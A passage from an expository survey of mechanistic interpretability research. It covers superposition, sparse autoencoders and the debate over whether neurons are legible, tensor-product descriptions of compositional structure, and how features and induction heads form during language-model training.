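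These networks were trained only to reproduce features that the experimenters had made independent of one another. The experiment shows that gradient descent puts features in superposition when they are numerous and rare, but it cannot show that text or images consist of such features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either. Suppose two neurons encode two features along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition.

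### Dictionaries learned from activations

If superposition is right, the units of knowledge are directions, and someone has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations h of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + c)  and  ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each item has a direction dᵢ of length one and a strength fᵢ, which is zero if the item is absent. The dictionary usually has many more items than h has numbers. Training minimises

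‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the items, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying any concepts, and name an item afterwards by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons after concluding that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Some of the resulting dictionary items represented Arabic script or DNA sequences. A human rater scored how well neurons and items could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median item scored 12. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted up to 34 million items from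 Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One item stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned up its strength, the model's output kept returning to the bridge, which matched the item's supposed meaning.

Many dictionary items are less reliable than that one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists splitting, absorption and error terms among the faults of learned features. Splitting means that an item in a small dictionary becomes several narrower items in a larger one. An item for birds might be replaced by separate items for canaries, penguins and gulls, so the number of concepts a model appears to have depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Error terms are the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and they may also affect what the model does.

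Absorption follows from the loss function. Suppose a model represents a canary as the sum of perpendicular "animal" and "canary" directions, each with strength 1. Using a separate dictionary item for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single item pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with the merged item, which leaves the "animal" item at zero for canaries. Anyone using the "animal" item to detect animals would unknowingly miss canaries. The penalty also biases strengths downward. If an item's true strength is *a* and it overlaps with no others, the loss is lowest at *a* − λ/2.

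Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on chance. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 items each on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, using the same data but different random seeds. Only about 30 per cent of the items were shared between seeds. The model and data were the same, so the differences came entirely from the method. They concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible-looking items in transformers with random weights, and the usual summary scores often do not distinguish these from items that reflect learning.

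By 2024 and 2025, the early optimism about these dictionaries had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that an item researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and that the dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Some researchers have since stopped looking for a fixed list of items. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

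This doesn't make the Golden Gate item an illusion, because an item can pass an intervention test even if a second dictionary would divide the same activations differently. But the autoencoder largely determines which items there are and how fine-grained they are.

### The return to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that the neurons of language models were as sparse a set of units as the items of sparse autoencoders, so describing a computation using neurons need not take more parts than using those items. Cammarata, who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons are legible as they are.

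In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of its input, one of which first passes through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h).

The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can fire in two directions, called poles, and may have a different function in each. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7 per cent have two related functions. The team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

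Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks polysemantic to someone who sees only the first and last steps. The cat-and-car neuron is a simpler case. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

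His best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and he reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions stood for coarser concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

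The language-model figures are harder to interpret. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects a change of model as well as changes in tools and standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. Better tools and a different idea of what counts as one meaning therefore account for most of the change.

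In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one in words. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because almost any description of a "Colorado" neuron will separate passages about Colorado from passages about everything else. Two other tests were stricter. In one, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that this procedure could in principle repair. In the other, they used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and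 colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### What neurons write

When a neuron fires, it adds its activation times a fixed vector to the vector that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at these output vectors as well as at what makes neurons fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description based only on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

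In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which helps explain why editing facts is difficult. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The family-tree network stored its facts in much the same way.

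*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons selected for the purpose detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, even though they need no training of their own.

### What counts as one meaning

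Cammarata says his percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one meaning or several depends on how weak an activation one counts, and on whether ships and steam engines belong to the same concept. When his team looked closely at strong activations only, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who worked out how a small network does modular addition, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

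The dispute is partly about words. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a conference paper, distinguishes five standards that researchers use for a unit with one meaning. The unit might

- fire on a coherent set of inputs,
- reliably detect a particular concept,
- have a short description,
- play one causal role, or
- resist division into smaller parts.

A unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron plays one causal role, but unrelated subjects activate it. The "iy" neuron has an understandable history, but someone who knew only its first meaning would not predict that "do it yourself" activates it. For checking what a model will do, being able to predict what activates a unit matters more than being able to find afterwards what those inputs have in common.

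A separate objection concerns how many neurons one would have to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of certain neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has so many more neurons. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is clear.

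The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions also hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and for new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. People would most like a warning from a model's internals in these situations. In Hindustan Times, Nanda raises the related worry that one can understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure of understanding all of it.

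Evidence from AlexNet, an older image network, conflicts with Cammarata's. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and found that the principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations. Cammarata blames the architecture of early networks for their messy layers, so he could accept this result for AlexNet and deny that it applies to modern models.

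Even if a transformer's neurons are legible, superposition can still occur elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, all of which write to vectors of 1,600 numbers, so fewer than one per cent of them can have output directions at right angles to all the others. Unless nearly all of these neurons repeat one another's work, their contributions must overlap in the shared vector, and any component that reads the vector must handle the interference. The case for looking for clean units among neurons has become strong for recent models, and the retrained InceptionV1 shows that the architecture can be at fault when a layer is full of unreadable neurons. This evidence does not show that the toy-model account is wrong about the vectors between layers.

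### The challenge from compositional structure

A list of active units, whether neurons or dictionary items, is not enough to represent a sentence. If a model represented "dog bites man" by adding a vector for each word, "man bites dog" would have the same sum. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar, more general argument against neural networks in 1988. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system explains why, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts with the same rule, so if it can form one, it can form the other. In a network of associations, nothing guarantees that the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network with reusable parts and rules for combining them would merely be a new way of running a symbolic system, and that the explanation would still lie in the symbols.

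In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a way to represent structures with vectors. It divides a structure into fillers, such as *dog*, and roles, such as *subject*, and gives each filler a vector f and each role a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers for "dog as subject". Adding the tables for all the filler-role pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

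For example, let *dog* be (2, 1) and *man* (1, 3), and let *subject* be (1, 0) and *object* (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "dog bites man" becomes a table with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), while "man bites dog" has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Adding the word vectors gives (3, 4) for both sentences. The first column of each table is the subject's vector and the second is the object's, so both words can be recovered. In general, a weighted sum of the columns recovers each word's vector, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

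Smolensky's scheme was a proposal for how one could design a network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it without being designed that way. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's activations by

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are, and training finds the vectors, W and b that fit best. They then put these approximations in place of the real activations and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. A good fit that lost something important would fail this test.

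### What DISCOVER found

McCoy and colleagues first trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, training each kind ten times on each task. The approximations worked best when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. The networks then produced entirely correct output from the approximations in more than 99 per cent of cases for 11 of the 12 combinations of task and network, and in 97.3 per cent for the other. The approximation failed when every letter had the same role, because the order of the letters was lost.

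A good fit is not guaranteed, because the formula is very restrictive. For instance, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. This is the same pattern of parallel differences as in king, man, woman and queen, applied to positions in a list. More freedom in the fit did not help by itself. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than roles based on position, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 positions.

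The task influenced which structure formed. Positions counted from the left generally described the copying networks better, and positions counted from the right generally described the reversing networks better. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, an approximation that ignored order worked well.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 XL. They trained a separate decoder to recover the words of a list or sentence from the activations at the full stop that followed it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, even when given approximations of the activations built from the roles of subject, verb and object. For more complicated sentences, approximations built from word positions worked much better than those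 built from grammatical roles, so the models seem to have stored mainly the sequence of words at the full stop.

The decoder often recovered the complicated sentences more accurately from the approximations than from the real activations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the models contain the structure in a noisy form, and that the formula reproduces it without the noise. But because the decoder was a new network, these experiments could not show that the language models themselves use the structure.

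To address this, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced its activations for the task's input with approximations, then let the model produce the answer itself. Its behaviour remained largely unchanged. In one targeted edit, they moved *clever* from the subject to the object in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Changing a disc on Othello-GPT's board gave the same type of evidence.

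McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has a separate feature for every combination, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", with no common parts. They fitted the formula on sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, and the formula correctly predicted the activations for sentences in which it was. The model must therefore encode subjects in a uniform way. The test does not measure how well the model handles combinations that are new to it, because its training data surely included many sentences with scientists as subjects.

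The results are strong evidence against the idea that networks trained on examples lack compositional structure. They do not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an architecture that *guarantees* systematic thought. A network that learns from data has only as much structure as training produced, and these experiments used sentences built from simple templates with a limited vocabulary. If the structure in language models is only approximate, as the noise may suggest, a purely symbolic description will miss some of what they do, including some of their errors. That would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's other claim, that a structured network would merely run a symbolic system.

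*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) takes the tensor product as a general hypothesis about language models and derives a range of interpretability methods from it. If the hypothesis is right, linear probes work because a weighted sum is enough to recover the filler of a role.

Researchers still have to propose the roles. If a network encodes only positions from the left, a description that uses positions from both ends will also fit it perfectly, because it contains the same information and more. A successful fit therefore shows that the description includes everything the rest of the network needs, but the description may also include distinctions the network does not make. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they set out to test whether *some* such structure fits, not to identify the exact one.

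### The missing history

McCoy and colleagues compare their work to that of a biologist who describes the structure of a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. Their formula describes the activations, but they do not assume that the network computes tensor products to produce them. The formula also does not explain how training led to that arrangement.

Superposition and recursive generalization can both produce a neuron that responds to things with no obvious connection. In superposition, training puts them in the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so hardly interfere. In recursive generalization, each new meaning develops from a neighbouring one. Cammarata proposed this second idea in a 2021 paper on image models, but he had not yet watched neurons change during training. The finished neuron can look the same either way, so telling the two histories apart requires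 copies of the network saved during training.

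## Watching representations form during language-model training

To study how a feature forms, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of open language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, for this kind of study. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the random start, ten from the first 512 training steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens and the whole run covers 300 billion. OLMo, another open family, includes a model of similar design with checkpoints up to 3 trillion tokens.

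Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI has to study that process. They want such a science to predict results from early signals, correct runs that go wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties. Checkpoints let researchers repeat any measurement of a finished model at many earlier points in training. This shows them when changes happen and in what order, though the causes are harder to establish.

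### Word frequencies first

Researchers usually track a training run with a loss curve, which averages over so many tokens that it hides most of what changes. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and colleagues followed the predictions for individual tokens. They compared models of about 124 million weights with n-gram models, which predict a word only from how often it has followed the preceding *n* − 1 words. A unigram model ignores the context, so it always gives "the" a higher probability than "zoologist", while a bigram model uses one preceding word.

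The language models' predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model around step 1,000. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order. This agrees with the theory of Im and colleagues, in which a transformer early in training is mostly a table of word pairs. But an n-gram comparison describes only a model's outputs, so it does not identify the features inside the model.

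### Matching features across checkpoints

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would not solve this problem, because separately trained autoencoders share too few concepts. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) instead trained one autoencoder on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of its concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent at the end. This method can detect a concept only if the finished model still has it, and only once its direction is close to the final one.

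A crosscoder avoids both restrictions by learning one dictionary from all the checkpoints together. Let h_t be the activations at checkpoint *t* for a particular token in a text. The crosscoder computes

f = σ(Σ_t W_t h_t + c)  and  ĥ_t = b_t + f₁d₁,t + f₂d₂,t + …

The function σ sets weak values to zero. For a given token, each item *i* has one strength fᵢ shared by all checkpoints but a separate direction dᵢ,t at each checkpoint. Training penalises the strength multiplied by the length of the direction, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the item does not help reconstruct the activations. The length therefore indicates when a feature is present, and the angle between its directions at two checkpoints indicates how much the network's encoding of the feature has changed.

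Because an item's strength is shared across checkpoints, it has to respond to the same texts at every checkpoint. A crosscoder would therefore tend to split a history like that of Cammarata's "iy" neuron into several items. This makes crosscoders better suited to showing when features form than how one meaning grew out of another.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features existed in the random starting network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. The researchers measured how long features lasted in the smaller model, and most of the new ones were present at more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so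 a feature that formed then had to be present at nearly all of the remaining checkpoints to pass 60 per cent.

Around step 1,000, most features also turned almost 90 degrees from their earlier directions. After that they turned slowly. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint would therefore miss many early features.

Features that peaked later in training tended to be somewhat more complex. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time when each feature peaked. Timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in rated complexity.

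The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, even though few features form in that period. Ge and colleagues attribute this fall to the model learning word statistics. Its predictions quickly came to match the actual frequencies of words and word pairs, and its loss approached the lowest value that those frequencies alone allow. The researchers call this period the statistical learning phase and the one after it the feature learning phase. Their method is designed to find sparse features, though, so it could miss information that an early network spreads over many activations.

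They also measured how much individual features contributed to performance. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with *teachers*, not *desk*. The researchers made the subject singular, recorded how much each feature's strength changed, and multiplied that change by how steeply the model's preference for the right verb varied with the feature's strength. Features for plural nouns began contributing earlier in training than features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". On this task and two others, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it. Each checkpoint therefore relied on these features, but the test does not show why training produced them.

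### From word fragments to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on three checkpoints of a model at a time. They used versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM with about a billion weights each, and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. After 128 million tokens of training, Pythia's accuracy was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. It rose to over 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level.

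To see which features mattered at each stage, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by its total over all three checkpoints. The examples below come from Pythia.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
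| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied largely on detectors for particular word fragments. Detectors for grammatical categories replaced many of them, and kept doing so long after accuracy had levelled off. In OLMo, more abstract features kept appearing up to 3 trillion tokens. At first, BLOOM had some detectors specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. By the end of training, French, English, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their most important features than before, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion tokens. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

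A flat test score is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts have stopped changing. The names of the features are less certain than the change itself, because people assigned them by reading the texts that activated each feature most, and early features were often hard to interpret. The feature scores also measure only the size of an effect, not its sign, so a feature with a high score can make the model's answers worse.

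*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable sequence in models of speech and text. The models' activations came to represent speech sounds, words and syntax in successive stages. Children go through similar stages, but the models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

### Induction heads

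Researchers know both how one mechanism, the induction head, works and when it forms. An attention step runs several heads in parallel. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every earlier position, then copies information from the positions whose keys match the query.

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B. The pattern suggests that C comes next, and two heads in different layers can work this out. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position:

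| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added information | – | follows A | follows B | follows C | follows A |

In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 has a query for "follows B". This matches the key at position 3, so the head copies the token there, C, and raises its probability as the next token. This works for any tokens, including random sequences that did not appear in training. A standard one-layer transformer cannot do it, because the key at position 3 would contain no information about the B before it.

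For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. At first the 500th token's loss was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of the run in both small and large models. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

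Induction heads formed in the same window, the only time the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The changes in individual predictions also fit the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" earlier in the text.

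### Testing the cause

Checkpoints can show that two changes coincide or that one comes before the other. This can rule out some explanations, since a head that forms after an ability appears cannot have caused it to appear. But a third change might cause both. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in this window the models might have learned, in general, to combine the work of different layers. That would make induction heads possible, along with many other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

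Disabling part of a saved checkpoint is a stronger test. Trott and a co-author studied how small Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Some attention heads began to attend to the adjective that indicates the meaning at about the time the model's representations of the two meanings separated. Disabling these heads reduced the separation in later checkpoints but had no effect in early ones. This shows when the model uses the heads, but not what made them form. To find out why an ability appears when it does, researchers have to change the training run and compare it with an unchanged one.

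Olsson and colleagues did this with what they called smeared keys. They replaced the key k_j at each position *j* with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

k′_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1).

Each head learns its own value of *s* between 0 and 1. The key for C now also contains information about the preceding B, so a single layer can perform induction. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, this change should produce a jump in one-layer models and move it earlier in deeper ones, and it did both. The one-layer result also counts against the rival explanation, because a one-layer model cannot combine the work of several layers.

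In small models without feed-forward layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints for these models, ran no tests that disabled heads, and found that smeared keys made less difference. Induction heads probably contribute to in-context learning in large models, but other mechanisms may account for much of it, especially later in training.

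Other models show similar timing. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that most induction heads in Pythia models emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads also emerge at similar checkpoints in runs with different seeds. Ge and colleagues found that features for repeated sequences mostly emerge between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after the heads form. They studied features in one middle layer rather than attention patterns, so the two dates do not contradict each other.

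### How gradual changes produce a jump

A sudden improvement does not require any part of the network to learn suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a model in which the output depends on the product of three quantities. In its simplest form, three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* have to reach a product of 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent gives

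da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and similar equations for *b* and *c*. If *b* and *c* are already 1, *a* grows fastest at the start, and the loss falls smoothly. If all three start at 0.1, however, *a* initially grows by only 0.01 per unit of time, because *b* and *c* are so small. By time 5 each number has doubled, but the product is still only 0.008. It passes 0.1 at about time 8 and reaches 0.9 by time 10.

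The more parts a mechanism has, the longer the delay. When the learned numbers start at 0.1, the product reaches one half at time 0.6 if one number has to be learned, 2.3 if two do, and 9.1 if all three do. The living-things network, with its two layers of weights, had S-shaped learning curves for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on small two-layer transformers. Each example contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by another image of one of those characters, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a while, as the network guessed between the two labels in the example, and then rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent as induction heads formed.

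The researchers then repeated the training while holding some of the internal activations at the values of a finished mechanism, which they call clamping. The jump remained when only the previous-token attention pattern was in place from the start. When the previous-token head's work and the matching of queries to keys were both in place, the network smoothly learned the last part, copying the label to the output. With only the matching in place, the curve was also much closer to smooth. They concluded that the previous-token head, the matching and the copying interact to produce the jump.

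Clamping also showed why induction heads form later on some datasets. More kinds of character slowed only the matching, and more labels slowed only the copying. Without clamping, both changes look like a later jump. These networks were small and did not learn from text, so the same three parts may not set the timing in a language model.

Researchers have begun to predict the delay from theory. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, which is the length of the text the network has to search. Doubling that length would make the head take about four times as long to form.

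### The local learning coefficient

Clamping requires researchers to know the mechanism in advance. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead divided training into stages with a general measure, the local learning coefficient. It describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Take a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

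V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where C and *m* are constants for that minimum. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

In a network with only two weights, if the loss rises as w₁² + w₂², the low-loss settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises as w₁² and does not depend on w₂, they form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. If it rises only as w₁⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is ¼. A lower λ means that the weights can change more without raising the loss, so one can also read it as a measure of how simple the network's solution is.

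Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. The definition strictly applies only at a minimum, which a network has not reached mid-training, but the estimates were stable in practice.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and divided the training into stages, placing a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes inside the model and in its predictions during each stage.

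| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came to match the frequencies of word pairs |
| 900–6,500 | The model began to use word position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction mechanism had already begun to read and write in the same part of the activations during the second stage, before any sign of this appeared in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

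The coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which suggests that the network became simpler in one respect while it was learning something new. The theory of saddles describes only increases in complexity, so it does not explain this fall. The coefficient also fell during two late stages in a second transformer, which was trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In those stages, the transformer performed better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, and the ordinary loss did not reveal the decline.

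The coefficient can signal a change before anyone knows the algorithm involved, unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking. But it does not show what changed, so Hoogland and colleagues had to search for a change in each stage, using measures suggested by earlier work on induction heads. Such a search may also find changes in stages whose boundaries are arbitrary. They say that a causal link between the coefficient and the development of structure has not yet been established.

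### When the output layer lags behind

Many of these dates depend on when a model's outputs improve. But the output layer is itself learning, so it may not yet express everything that the layers below it encode. It gives each token *v* a score, h · w_v, where *h* is the last hidden state and w_v is that token's row of weights. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

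An improvement can therefore come from the hidden state, the output weights or both.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a crosscoder to the output weights of three Pythia models. These weights reorganised mainly between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. Ge and colleagues dated most features in the same model's middle layer to around step 1,000, so the probe result supports the worry that a crosscoder looking for sparse features misses some early information.

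A slow output layer is only part of the explanation. When the researchers combined the hidden states from step 512 with output layers from other intermediate checkpoints, accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" remained at chance. The hidden states had to change before any of these layers could use the information. Later output weights did, however, improve predictions of ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, replacing the output layer at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 reduced the loss by 1.5.

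He and colleagues also trained small models from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, changing only the learning rate of the output layer. With each fourfold increase, its features peaked in half as many steps, at step 128, 64 and 32, and the gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed closed sooner. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. At least in these models, the output layer's learning rate therefore affects when an ability becomes visible. But they trained each version only once, and the output layer held 42 per cent of the weights, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

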